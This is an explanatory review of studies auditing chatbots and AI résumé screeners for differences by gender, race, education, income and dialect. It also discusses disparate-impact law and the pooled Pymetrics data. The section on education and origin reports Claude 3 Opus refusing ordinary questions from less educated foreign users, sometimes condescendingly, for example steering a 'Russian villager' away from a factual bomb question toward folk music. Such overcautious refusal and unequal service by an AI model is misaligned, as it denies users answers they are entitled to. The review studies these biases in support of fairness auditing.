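*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI, applied this method to 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent in real conversations between late 2023 and January 2024. The researchers generated new replies to each prompt as if the user had a name typical of women or men, or of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. They replayed only the first message of each chat, since later messages depend on the first reply. ChatGPT received the name through its memory feature or custom instructions, a profile that users can write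 about themselves.

A single pair of replies proves little, since a chatbot's replies vary at random. One user asked for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT picked each meaning half the time, whatever the name. In a quarter of the pairs, the woman would get teaching projects and the man engineering projects, and in another quarter the reverse would happen. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of harmful stereotypes, which would give zero in this case. The name did influence which meaning ChatGPT chose, but the influence disappeared when the request was for "some" projects instead of "5". The effect of a name can depend on small details of the request, which is a good reason to test many real prompts instead of a few invented ones.

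GPT-4o graded the replies. When it knew which group had received which reply, it labelled almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, often even if the replies were swapped. Eloundou and colleagues next hid the groups and had GPT-4o choose which reply would stereotypically go to which group. Its ratings of gender stereotypes then correlated at 0.86 with the average human rating. The correlations for race were weaker, at 0.75 for Asian-white comparisons, 0.67 for Black-white and only 0.34 for Hispanic-white.

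They found no statistically significant differences in reply quality by gender or race. For the newer models, names led to harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than one in a thousand random chats. The rate was highest when users asked for a story, at over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1% for the other models. Reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that rewards preferred replies, made these stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times less common. Before that stage, GPT-4o mini answered "What is 44:4" with a ratio of adults to infants when the user was named Melissa, and with chromosomes and genetic algorithms when the user was named Anthony. The finished model answered both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

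These results are reassuring about names, but they cover only a small part of what could differ between groups. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The instructions accompanying a custom profile also described the profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests, so a product without such instructions might respond more strongly to the same name. Even within ChatGPT, stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that groups also differ in what they ask and how they write, and that swapping names cannot reveal the resulting gaps.

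OpenAI added internal evaluations as a result of the study, and other researchers have since tested stronger signals than names. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before 30 requests for career advice. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B never refused anyone. GPT-4 used more cautious words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger men than with older women born in the United States. The difference was one extra cautious word every two or three replies. It could easily be chance, because comparing every pair of eight identities on four measures for two models gives 224 comparisons, and about 11 of these would pass the usual 5% test even if identity had no effect. The researchers did not correct for this and describe their results as exploratory.

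Tests that stop after one reply may also miss differences that develop later in a conversation. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) shows how to extend the comparison by taking one first reply to each question from each of 18 models, then continuing the conversation from that reply with different simulated clients. Some models withdrew correct advice when a client challenged it. Among conversations whose advice passed the benchmark's threshold, the share that still failed a critical need of the client ranged from 38% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The clients send different messages, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of a group signal. But fixing the first reply solves the problem that led Eloundou and colleagues to stop after the first reply, and researchers could use the same design with clients who differ only in a group signal.

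### Descriptions of education, English and origin

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found much larger effects than OpenAI did. They placed a short description of the user before multiple-choice questions, 1,000 about science and 817 about common misconceptions, and counted correct answers. Lower accuracy for one group is worse service because the correct answer is the same for everyone, whereas different advice may sometimes suit different users.

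The study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. These models are now old, although AAAI, a large AI conference, published the study only in March 2026. In the best-controlled experiment, the two descriptions in each pair used similar language and listed the same hobbies, and only the education differed. The table shows accuracy on science questions.

| | No description | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
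|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Low education reduced Claude's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points for American users and by 25.5 for Iranian users. Being Iranian made almost no difference for highly educated users. A test that varied only education or only nationality could therefore have shown very little effect.

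Llama's results show why the comparison should be between two descriptions, not between a description and none. Its accuracy fell by 21 points for the highly educated American, more than for the less educated one. Most of that drop must come from having any description in the prompt. MIT News' *Study* reports significant drops for less educated users across all three models and both sets of questions, but in this experiment GPT-4 showed no significant differences, and Llama did better on the questions about misconceptions with most of the descriptions than without one.

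Across the experiments, Claude also declined to choose an answer for 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the user was not described and 3.0% for less educated Americans. The rates for GPT-4 and Llama stayed below 2% for every group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude's refusals and judged 43.7% of those to less educated users condescending or mocking. When a question about bombs came from a user described as a Russian villager, Claude declined to discuss weapons and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. Without the description, it correctly answered that the bombs were nuclear.

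These effects are hard to attribute to any one part of a description. In the main experiment, the educated native speaker is a neuroscientist from Boston who writes standard English, while the less educated one fixes old cars in Texas and writes "schoolin'" and "ain't". The two differ in profession, hobbies, region and dialect as well as education. The matched pairs remove some of these differences, but the choice of description still matters: with a separate set of descriptions of less educated Iranians, Claude's accuracy on the science questions was about 80% instead of 69%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated descriptions may be caricatures, and that people don't usually introduce themselves this way before asking a question.

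### Four signals for the same group

If two descriptions of similar people can give results 10 points apart, a single signal may be a poor test of how a model treats a group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, examined this directly by sending the same requests with four different signals of race and gender:

- **Names:** a note in the chatbot's memory gives the user a first name typical of a group. The names came from three separate lists.
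- **Dialect:** a language model translates the request into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak.
- **Chat history:** the request follows an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group. The conversations came from two datasets.
- **Stated identity:** a note in the memory says, for example, that the user is a Black male.

The requests cover health, salary and legal advice. In one, a user with two days of unexplained weight loss asks whether to see a doctor. In another, a user who works over 40 hours a week without overtime pay asks whether the employer is breaking the law. GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, had to answer yes or no, or name a salary in dollars. A physician had checked that race and gender should not affect the answers to the health questions. The study measures differences in the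 advice rather than its quality, because a "yes" is not necessarily the better answer.

For each request, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far each signal shifted the answer from the one the model gave with no signal. They then correlated these shifts across requests. If all four signals conveyed only that the user is Black, they should shift the answer to a given request in the same way.

| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
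|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, chat histories from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same group, chat history and other signals | 0.7 |
| Same group, dialect and other signals | 0.49 |
| Black and white users, same signal | 0.98 |

The correlation averaged only 0.66 when prompts signalled the same group with different types of signal. How a prompt signalled race therefore affected the pattern of answers more than which race it signalled. Much of a signal's effect must be unrelated to the group. For example, any note in the memory may make a model more or less likely to say yes.

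But a correlation of 0.98 doesn't mean the models treated Black and white users alike. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of "yes" answers.

| | No signal | Black user | Shift | White user | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 50 | 40 | −10 | 45 | −5 |
| Request 2 | 60 | 58 | −2 | 63 | +3 |
| Request 3 | 70 | 75 | +5 | 80 | +10 |

The shifts correlate perfectly, yet the white user receives "yes" answers 5 points more often on every request. A difference that is the same for every request produces a group gap but doesn't affect the correlation.

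Random variation also affects the correlations. Each health request has 100 versions with Black names from each list but only one in dialect, so chance largely averages out for names and much less for dialect. This makes the figure of 0.49 too low. Chance variation in the answer without a signal pushes all the correlations up, including the 0.98, because it enters every shift that uses that answer. The correlations are good evidence that the signals are not interchangeable, but they are not exact measures of how much the signals have in common.

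The gaps themselves are more direct evidence. Black and white users received nearly the same answers on average when names and chat histories signalled race, but often received different answers when dialect and stated identity did. Llama told Black users less often than white users that their treatment was illegal, and the size of this gap depended on the signal. GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to the legal questions more often for Black users than for white users with some signals, and less often with others. A researcher who used only one signal could have reported a bias against Black users, a bias in their favour or no bias.

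### Why the gap changes with the signal

One reason is that some signals are much weaker than others. Tonneau and colleagues used Llama to predict each user's race from the prompt. They also calculated each prompt's reading level in US school grades, because a signal can make a prompt longer or more complex.

| Signal | Black users whom Llama identified as Black | Change in reading level compared with no signal |
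|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | +1.6 grades |
| Dialect | 14.8% | −0.7 grades |
| Names | 4.8% to 11.5% | +1.1 to +1.3 grades |
| Chat history | 0.1% to 1.7% | +4.5 to +5.1 grades |

Llama guessed that nearly everyone was white unless the prompt stated otherwise. With one of the name lists, it guessed "Black" for 4.9% of Black names and at most 1.7% of white names. Suppose it answers yes 8 percentage points more often when it infers that a user is Black. A test using those names would find a gap of about 0.3 points (3.2% of 8), while a test that stated the user's race would find almost all 8. A name test that finds no gap may therefore show only that the model rarely infers race from names. Users whose name is the only signal would then get similar answers on average, but those who reveal their race in some other way might not.

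This calculation treats Llama's guess as a measure of how the model interprets the prompt when it gives advice. Tonneau and colleagues caution that the guess may be a poor measure because the model made it in response to a separate instruction.

A weak signal can shrink a gap but cannot reverse it. A reversal is possible if the signal also changes something else that affects the answer, such as reading level. For each additional grade of reading level, Llama's share of "yes" answers fell by about 1.3 percentage points on health questions and 1.7 on legal ones. At that rate, a chat history that adds five grades would lower the share on health questions by more than 6 points.

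Most of that effect cancels out of the gap, because Black and white users both have a chat history. It does not cancel for dialect, because Tonneau and colleagues compare the dialect version with the original request in standard English, which carries no signal. The dialect version's simpler reading level alone would raise the share of "yes" answers to health questions by about 0.8 points, more than the 0.3 points that their regression attributes to the signalled race. The comparison also includes any other effect of having a language model rewrite the request.

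The same regression suggests that Llama's answers follow its own guess about the user's race more closely than the signal in the prompt, as Tonneau and colleagues conclude. With reading level held constant, the share of "yes" answers to both health and legal questions is 5.9 percentage points higher when Llama guesses that the user is Black. A signal that the user is Black lowers the share by 1.7 points in the legal questions.

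That conclusion is plausible, but the regression supports it only weakly. When the prompt states the user's race, Llama's guess is almost always right, so both effects should apply. Together they imply that stating a Black identity would raise the share of "yes" answers to legal questions by about 4 points compared with stating a white one. But the direct comparison found that Llama gave Black users fewer "yes" answers. This mismatch probably arises because the regression does not control for the type of signal. Nearly two-fifths of the prompts contain a chat history, and Llama almost never guessed "Black" for those. The apparent effect of the guess may therefore partly reflect a difference between prompts with and without a chat history. Comparing guesses within one type of signal would avoid this problem.

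Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals, choosing ones that real users produce, and controlling for confounders such as reading level. An analyst who wants to explain a gap in a deployed chatbot also needs to know how common each signal is. If stating one's race changed the score by 8 points but occurred in only 1% of a group's chats, it would contribute 0.08 points to the group gap. A dialect that changed the score by 2 points and appeared in 20% of the group's chats would contribute 0.4 points. The signal with the largest effect in a test may therefore contribute the least to the actual gap, and the analyst needs conversation logs to find out how often each signal occurs.

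### Dialect as both wording and group signal

An analyst can change a name in a chatbot's memory without changing the request, but can't change the dialect of a request without changing its wording. In one of the translations, "I have been bruising easily for 12 hours" becomes "I been bruizin' easy for 12 hours". This changes the grammar, spelling and reading level, as well as what can be inferred about the writer. A native speaker of the dialect reviewed the translations, but even a perfect translation would change several of these features at once.

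A dialect test therefore measures the combined effect of wording and inferred identity. That may be the right quantity for finding out whether speakers of the dialect get different advice, since they experience both effects together. But the test cannot distinguish a reaction to race from a reaction to unusual grammar in general. Van Koevering and Field's test of gendered wording has the same limitation.

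Combining dialect with a stated identity could separate the effect of wording from the effect of inferred race. Suppose switching from standard English to dialect lowers a score by 6 points when the prompt includes no description of the user, but by only 2 points when both versions state that the user is white, and also by 2 when both state that the user is Black. Then 2 points come from the wording itself, and the other 4 presumably come from what the model infers about the user's race. This works only if the stated identity overrides the inference from dialect. Llama recognised stated identities almost perfectly, but that does not show what it would do when the dialect and the stated identity conflict.

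The dialect also needs to be realistic. *Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025) used a language model to rewrite film reviews in the styles of different groups, and the version for a Black man includes "fo shizzle". A model's response to such a caricature is weak evidence of how it treats the people being caricatured.

### What a model infers about a user's expertise

A model may form an internal estimate of who the user is from the signal before it replies. Asking the model to guess reveals this estimate only indirectly. With an open model, researchers can instead examine the numbers it computes as it reads the prompt. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) did this for expertise in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

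They first gave each model sentences from an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and from a novice, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". At a chosen layer, the model represents each sentence as a long list of numbers, $h$. The average list for experts minus the average list for novices gives a direction, $e$. The expertise score of any new prompt measures how far its own list lies in that direction:

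$$E=\frac{h\cdot e}{\lVert e\rVert}$$

To check that this direction affects the replies, they used a technique called steering, adding a multiple of $e$ to the model's numbers while it was answering. Steering towards expertise made the replies harder to read, and steering away made them simpler. Steering also changed decisions in a test where the models judged candidates for an IT job. Gemma 2 2B recommended hiring 49.6% of them without steering, 74.6% with steering towards expertise and 24.8% with steering away from it.

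Fuentes and Mueller then ran a paired-prompt test with 2,000 questions from 20 professions. Each question ended with a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman". They compared the expertise score and reading level of the replies. Stating a profession relevant to the question generally raised the expertise score, as it should. Replies to adults scored higher than replies to children, and replies to college graduates scored higher than replies to other people in two of the three models.

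The paper also reports that race, gender and income changed the expertise score, even though race and gender hardly changed the reading level of the replies. It concludes that tests of a model's outputs can miss biases in its internal representations. The evidence for race and gender is weaker than that conclusion suggests. According to the caption to the main results, the differences by race and gender were not significant. For the hiring task, the main text describes differences between demographic groups, but the appendix reports no significant ones. Gemma 2 2B's average scores in that task ranged only from 34.9 to 35.1.

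The differences also don't follow a simple stereotype. Gemma 2 9B's expertise scores were relatively high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users and, in a finer comparison, considerably lower for white men than for other groups.

Income is the more informative case because it also affected the replies. People who described themselves as low-income generally received simpler text than those who described themselves as high-income. In Gemma 2 9B, at least, something other than this measure of expertise must account for the simpler text, because low-income users had high expertise scores and a higher score should make the reply more complex.

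Inferred expertise is a mediator in the sense of the earlier sections, except that it lies inside the model. Evidence that a signal changes the mediator, and that the mediator can change the reply, does not show how much of a gap passes through it. Fuentes and Mueller also steered the model very strongly, adding or subtracting at least five times the average difference between expert and novice sentences. This is probably a far larger change than a user's race or income would ever cause.

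The direct test would be to equalise the mediator. For each question, a researcher could set the expertise score of the low-income version to its value in the high-income version, let the model answer, and measure how much of the gap in reading level remains. For Gemma 2 9B, the gap might widen.

Anyone making such an intervention would also have to decide which differences in expertise are allowable. A chatbot should probably give a software developer a more technical answer about code than it gives a beginner. Setting everyone's expertise score to the same value would remove that useful adjustment along with any unfair one. Equalising scores only among users who state the same profession and education would keep the useful adjustment. Similarly, Jackson would have doctors consider a patient's blood pressure but not their insurance.

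## Hiring tools: qualifications, proxies and group signals that survive redaction

In hiring, the choice of allowable variables is partly a legal matter. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Its "disparate impact" doctrine covers hiring methods that disadvantage one of these groups even if nobody intended it. A case has up to three steps:

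1. The applicant shows that the method selects one group less often. Under the four-fifths rule, a gap deserves scrutiny if the group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant.
2. The employer can justify the gap by showing that the criteria behind it are job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would have met the employer's needs.

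The four-fifths rule requires only the size of a gap, but the business necessity defence depends on which features produce it.

US agencies are retreating from the disparate impact doctrine. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the Federal Trade Commission argued in August 2026 that such cases effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring. These are presumably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Rescinding them would not abolish the doctrine, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

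### How PopResume builds résumés and splits the gap

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to separate the job-related part of a gap in résumé scores from the rest. A test that only swaps the name on a résumé cannot do this, because it leaves the qualifications unchanged. Real résumés rarely state the applicant's race or gender, so Yu and colleagues built 60,884 artificial ones:

- They took the gender, race, age, state and education of employed people aged 18 to 44 from the 2023 American Community Survey. The sample covers five occupations, including nurses, software developers and construction labourers.
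- They predicted each person's years of experience with a model trained on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the survey that supplied the career histories in the study of wages.
- They drew first names from official records by gender and age, and surnames by race.
- Fixed rules turned each profile into a résumé, with schools, employers and duties drawn from lists for that occupation.

Men and women in the dataset therefore differ in education and experience roughly as they do in the workforce. But everyone in the survey sample has a job, and the qualifications of people who apply and are turned away may differ in other ways.

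In the causal diagram, gender can affect the score directly, through qualifications (education and experience), and through proxies (the applicant's name and address). Yu and colleagues call the route through proxies the redlining path. Age and race are background variables that gender does not influence.

A path-specific effect is the change in an outcome when group membership changes along some causal routes and stays the same along the others. Write $S(d,b,r)$ for the average score when the direct route takes its value from group $d$, qualifications from group $b$ and proxies from group $r$, with 0 for women and 1 for men. The effects are

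$$\text{direct}=S(1,0,0)-S(0,0,0)$$

$$\text{qualifications}=\tfrac12\big\{[S(1,1,1)-S(1,0,1)]+[S(1,1,0)-S(1,0,0)]\big\}$$

$$\text{proxies}=\tfrac12\big\{[S(1,1,1)-S(1,1,0)]+[S(1,0,1)-S(1,0,0)]\big\}$$

They add up to the total effect, $S(1,1,1)-S(0,0,0)$. Qualifications and proxies can be changed in either order, so Yu and colleagues average the results from both orders, as Shapley values did for topic and wording.

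This approach treats group membership as a cause, which equalising a mediator does not. For example, $S(1,0,0)$ describes a male applicant with the education and name he would have had as a woman. This problem of incompatible worlds led epidemiologists to prefer equalising. But the formula for estimating $S(1,0,0)$ is the same as the one for giving men the mediators of women of the same age and race. So readers who doubt that gender can be a cause in this sense can still treat the results as a split of the gap between men and women of the same age and race.

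The estimator combines two kinds of model. One predicts scores from the résumé variables, and the other predicts group membership, which is used to calculate weights for correcting the first model's errors. The estimator is "doubly robust", meaning roughly that errors in one kind of model do little harm if the other is accurate. Yu and colleagues fit both kinds with XGBoost on four-fifths of the data at a time and apply them to the remaining fifth.

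### Direct effects without a direct route

Four language models scored the text résumés from 0 to 100 for suitability. Four models that can read images scored pictures of the same résumés, with and without a computer-generated photo of the applicant. The study covered five occupations and analysed gender and race separately, which made 120 tests. The table gives some of the gender results in points, and positive numbers are in men's favour.

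| Model and occupation | Total | Direct | Proxies | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.03 | −0.88 | −0.78 | 1.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, software developers | 1.19 | −0.11 | −1.46 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants | 1.08 | 5.25 | −6.21 | 2.03 |
| Mistral 7B, nurses | −1.65 | 3.42 | −4.63 | −0.44 |
| InternVL2 8B, construction labourers, no photo | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
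| InternVL2 8B, construction labourers, with photo | 7.16 | 7.36 | −0.39 | 0.19 |

GPT-4o-mini gave male and female software developers almost the same average score because the direct and indirect effects of gender worked in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues found 6 cases in which such effects cancelled out. They argue that an auditor who looked only at outcomes would wrongly conclude that the system was fair. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, not average scores, so it could still detect a gap if the two groups' scores were spread differently around the cut-off. In 53 of the 120 tests, both qualifications and proxies had a statistically significant effect.

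The direct effects are harder to believe. Yu and colleagues report significant ones in 49 of the 80 tests without photos, and suggest that models infer gender or race from names or education and use it in scoring. But if a model infers gender from a name, the effect passes through the name, so it belongs to the proxy route. The fixed rules generate each résumé from the applicant's education, experience, name, state and age. A man and a woman who match on all of these get the same kind of résumé, so a model that receives nothing else must give them the same average score. The true direct effect is therefore zero, for the same reason that equalising a chatbot's whole input leaves no residual.

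The likely cause is that the analysis simplifies the variables. To make the estimates more stable, Yu and colleagues group seven levels of education into three, the states into four regions, and first names into categories such as "male-typical" and "neutral". The screening model still receives the full details. Suppose it gives 70 points for a bachelor's degree and 60 for an associate's degree, which takes about two years. Both count as "medium" education in the analysis. If 80% of the men and 60% of the women in that category have a bachelor's degree, the men average 68 points and the women 66. The analysis would report a direct effect of 2 points, although the model responded only to the degree. This is the same omitted variable bias that arose when a representation of careers discarded too much information.

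Overlap is also poor, because estimating $S(1,0,0)$ requires men with names typical of women, and there are few of them. In the accountants' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, being a man appears to add 5.3 points directly, while having a man's name and address appears to subtract 6.2. The model could learn an applicant's gender mainly from the name, so these two large estimates probably arise because the analysis failed to separate gender from names.

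Adding the direct and proxy effects avoids having to separate them. For the software developers, the combined effect is −1.66 points with GPT-4o-mini and −1.57 with Llama. Both offset some or all of men's advantage in qualifications. The finding that opposing effects can cancel out therefore still holds, though part of the combined effect may come from differences in education within the broad categories.

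Photos provide better evidence of direct effects, because they show the applicant's apparent gender and are neither a qualification nor one of the listed proxies. Adding a photo raised InternVL2's direct effect for construction labourers from 0.14 to 7.36 points. The simplified categories were the same in both versions, so they cannot explain the increase. Yu and colleagues found that the direct effect was noticeably larger with photos in 8 of 20 comparisons. An employer could prevent such increases by not giving the model photos.

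Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked whether their method recovers a known bias. A dataset in *LIBERTy* (2026) could be used for such a check, because its artificial CVs come from a fixed causal graph in which gender affects the hiring label only through variables such as education and work experience. If the method found a direct effect of gender on those labels, that result would be an error.

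### What redaction leaves behind

Removing names and addresses would close the proxy route as PopResume defines it. But résumés contain other group signals that are harder to delete. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested how much nine open-weight models could infer from the "Additional information" section, where applicants describe their interests and community activities.

They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which were identical up to the additional information section. In one version, that section was neutral. In the other 30, it suggested that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese through explicit, community-related or subtle signals, with two texts for each combination of group and signal type. Every version listed only English under languages.

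The models had to name one of the five groups or answer that they could not tell. They identified the intended group 75.7% of the time. Every model was always right when the signals were explicit, but with subtle signals the rate ranged from 8.6% for the worst model to 69.0% for the best. The overall figure depends on how many résumés have each kind of signal. Without the third that had explicit signals, it would be about 64%, and on real résumés it could be much higher or lower. The range for subtle signals is more useful, because it shows that redaction may work reasonably well with one screening model and poorly with another.

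Keeping the language field constant answers a question left open by Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They created 4,100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, choosing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest the applicant's ethnicity and gender. Gemini 3 Flash inferred ethnicity almost perfectly, scoring 0.972 out of 1. It did about as well after they removed the hobbies, then the volunteering, then the activities. When they also removed the languages, its score fell to 0.130.

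This shows that languages are enough to reveal ethnicity, but not that the other markers reveal little. Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they never tested the other markers without them. As with topic and wording in the chatbot example, how much each feature appears to contribute depends on the order of removal. Chen and Xiao's results show that activities and interests can reveal ethnicity without languages. For gender, by contrast, Tan and colleagues found that languages added almost nothing, while activities raised the score from 0.474 to 0.774 and volunteering and hobbies raised it to 0.980.

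### From recognising a group to treating it differently

A model can identify an applicant's group without scoring that group differently. When Chen and Xiao asked the same nine models to rate each résumé's suitability from 0 to 100, any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points. Most models shortlisted every applicant, so their shortlisting decisions could not reveal a gap.

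In another test, the models appeared severely biased when they had to choose between two résumés, but not when they could declare a tie. Each model compared a résumé containing the extra section with the same résumé without it. When the models had to choose, Chen and Xiao compared the selection rates with those for Anglo applicants and obtained a ratio of 0.39, far below four-fifths. But the models strongly favoured whichever résumé came first. They also chose résumés with neutral additional information 64.8% of the time, more often than those suggesting any of the five groups, including the Anglo one. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons.

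Chen and Xiao conclude that the forced choice produced the ratio. This is a convincing criticism of the audit, but an employer with two equally good applicants and one interview slot also has to choose. If it asks a model to pick the better of the two and does not allow ties, the same arbitrary preferences will affect real people. An audit should therefore use the employer's decision rule.

Tan and colleagues allowed ties and still found differences between groups. They tested 18 models in two ways. In the first test, a model compared a résumé containing markers with the same résumé without them. In the second, it scored all 41 versions for each job separately, and only the versions with the highest score counted as shortlisted. Résumés suggesting a Chinese man generally did best in both tests. Those suggesting an Indian applicant did worst in the direct comparisons, and those suggesting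 a Malay woman did worst in the shortlisting.

The rankings make the gaps look larger than they are. In the shortlisting test without explanations, the most and least successful groups differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points in how often they reached the top score. That still matters for applicants. Asking models to explain their decisions raised the average to 7.2 points, but the effect varied between models and was not statistically consistent.

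These results are compatible with the tiny differences in average scores that Chen and Xiao found. A résumé that scores one point below the best version drops off the shortlist, so a small shift in scores can produce a larger gap in selection. Chen and Xiao also calculated how often each group reached the top score, but with only 20 base résumés, their estimates were too imprecise to be informative. Tan and colleagues used 100 jobs and also varied languages, which Chen and Xiao deliberately held constant.

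### When a feature is both a qualification and a group signal

Tan and colleagues treat all the markers as irrelevant to the job, so they count any difference the markers cause as unjustified. They concede this is debatable. Membership of a robotics club, one of their male markers, might indicate technical interest that an employer could reasonably value. PopResume would have to assign such a feature to either the qualification route or the proxy route.

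The feature could be treated as a qualification because it may predict performance. Revealing gender can't be enough to disqualify it, since education and experience also reveal gender to some extent whenever men and women differ in them. An employer who ignored every such feature would have little left to assess.

But a feature may predict performance ratings solely because it reveals a person's group. Suppose an employer has equal numbers of male and female staff who work equally well, but biased managers rate the men 80 and the women 70. Forty per cent of the men and 10% of the women once belonged to a robotics club. Former club members then have an average rating of 78, compared with 74 for everyone else. A model trained on these ratings will predict 4 more points for former members, although membership makes no difference to ratings among men or among women.

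Checking the prediction within each group exposes this problem and allows a more precise split. Suppose that, among applicants of the same gender, robotics club members perform 2 points better, but a screening tool gives them 6 extra points. With the same membership rates as before, the tool adds 1.8 points to the gender gap (30% of 6). Of these, 0.6 points reflect the feature's value as a qualification, and the other 1.2 come from the tool overvaluing it. Assigning the first part to qualifications and the second to proxies avoids penalising the employer for using relevant information or excusing the overvaluation.

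Such a calculation needs a trustworthy measure of job performance, which neither set of artificial résumés has. It also does not show whether the 0.6 points are fair. If schools discouraged girls from joining robotics clubs, someone could reasonably object to counting membership even if it predicts performance perfectly. Under Jackson's distinction between allowable and non-allowable variables, the analyst decides whether to count it. Under Title VII, the employer would also have to consider whether a direct test of technical skill would serve the same purpose with a smaller gap.

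Tan and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that job relevance explains their results. First, the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, although a robotics club should matter more for some jobs than for others. Second, when résumés differed only in the languages listed, all four models tested most often preferred the Chinese-associated version, although no job description required a particular language. The language test is the stronger evidence because it leaves out clubs and hobbies. A second language might still be useful in a job that doesn't require one, but it is hard to see why Mandarin would be the most useful for so many different jobs.

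### Pymetrics and the gaps that pooling hid

Most evidence on hiring tools comes from artificial applicants, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of a deployed system from Pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

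The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current staff in a role from random people in the Pymetrics database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and Bommasani and colleagues treat 0.5 as the cut-off for a recommendation. They consider applicants who score below that very likely to be rejected, since the average position attracted 2,404 applications.

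Pymetrics had pooled all its applicants and found no gap that would prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their data. The system recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, and the researchers got a different result when they did the same.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
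|---|---|---|
| Pooled recommendation rate | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations needed there to match the most selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Adverse impact here means failing the four-fifths rule, with a correction for testing many positions at once. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact against Black applicants.

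The gaps in the affected positions were large. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to them, so the 11,513 missing recommendations put their recommendation rate about 29 percentage points below that of the most selected group. Making up that shortfall would raise the pooled rate for Black applicants to about 60%, slightly above the white rate. The pooled gap is modest because better results elsewhere offset large gaps in a minority of positions.

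Pooling can hide a gap in two ways. One is that the groups apply for different jobs, as in this invented example.

| Position | Group A's recommendation rate | Group B's recommendation rate | Share of group A's applications | Share of group B's applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 50% | 35% | 80% | 30% |
| Warehouse worker | 80% | 70% | 20% | 70% |

Group B has a lower recommendation rate than group A in both positions, but its pooled rate is higher (59.5% compared with 56%) because more of its members apply for the job with the higher recommendation rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If position is the mediator and group B receives group A's mix of applications, group B's rate falls to 42%. Its pooled advantage of 3.5 points then becomes a residual disparity of 14 points in group A's favour.

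Gaps in different positions can also cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. If each job has the same number of applicants, half of them men, the pooled recommendation rates for men and women are equal. Men and women already apply for the same mix of jobs, so equalising position changes nothing and the residual disparity is also zero. The discrimination is visible only in separate figures for each position, so an average decomposition can use position as a mediator but cannot replace those figures.

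Checking each position separately makes gaps harder to detect because each check includes fewer applicants. In the invented example, group B's recommendation rate for analysts is 70% of group A's. With 100 applicants from each group, the difference is statistically significant in a standard test ($z\approx2.1$), but with 50 from each it is not ($z\approx1.5$). Small positions can therefore pass the four-fifths rule for lack of data. Only 40.2% of applicants in the Pymetrics data reported their race, and Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions where fewer than 30 did, so they probably missed some gaps.

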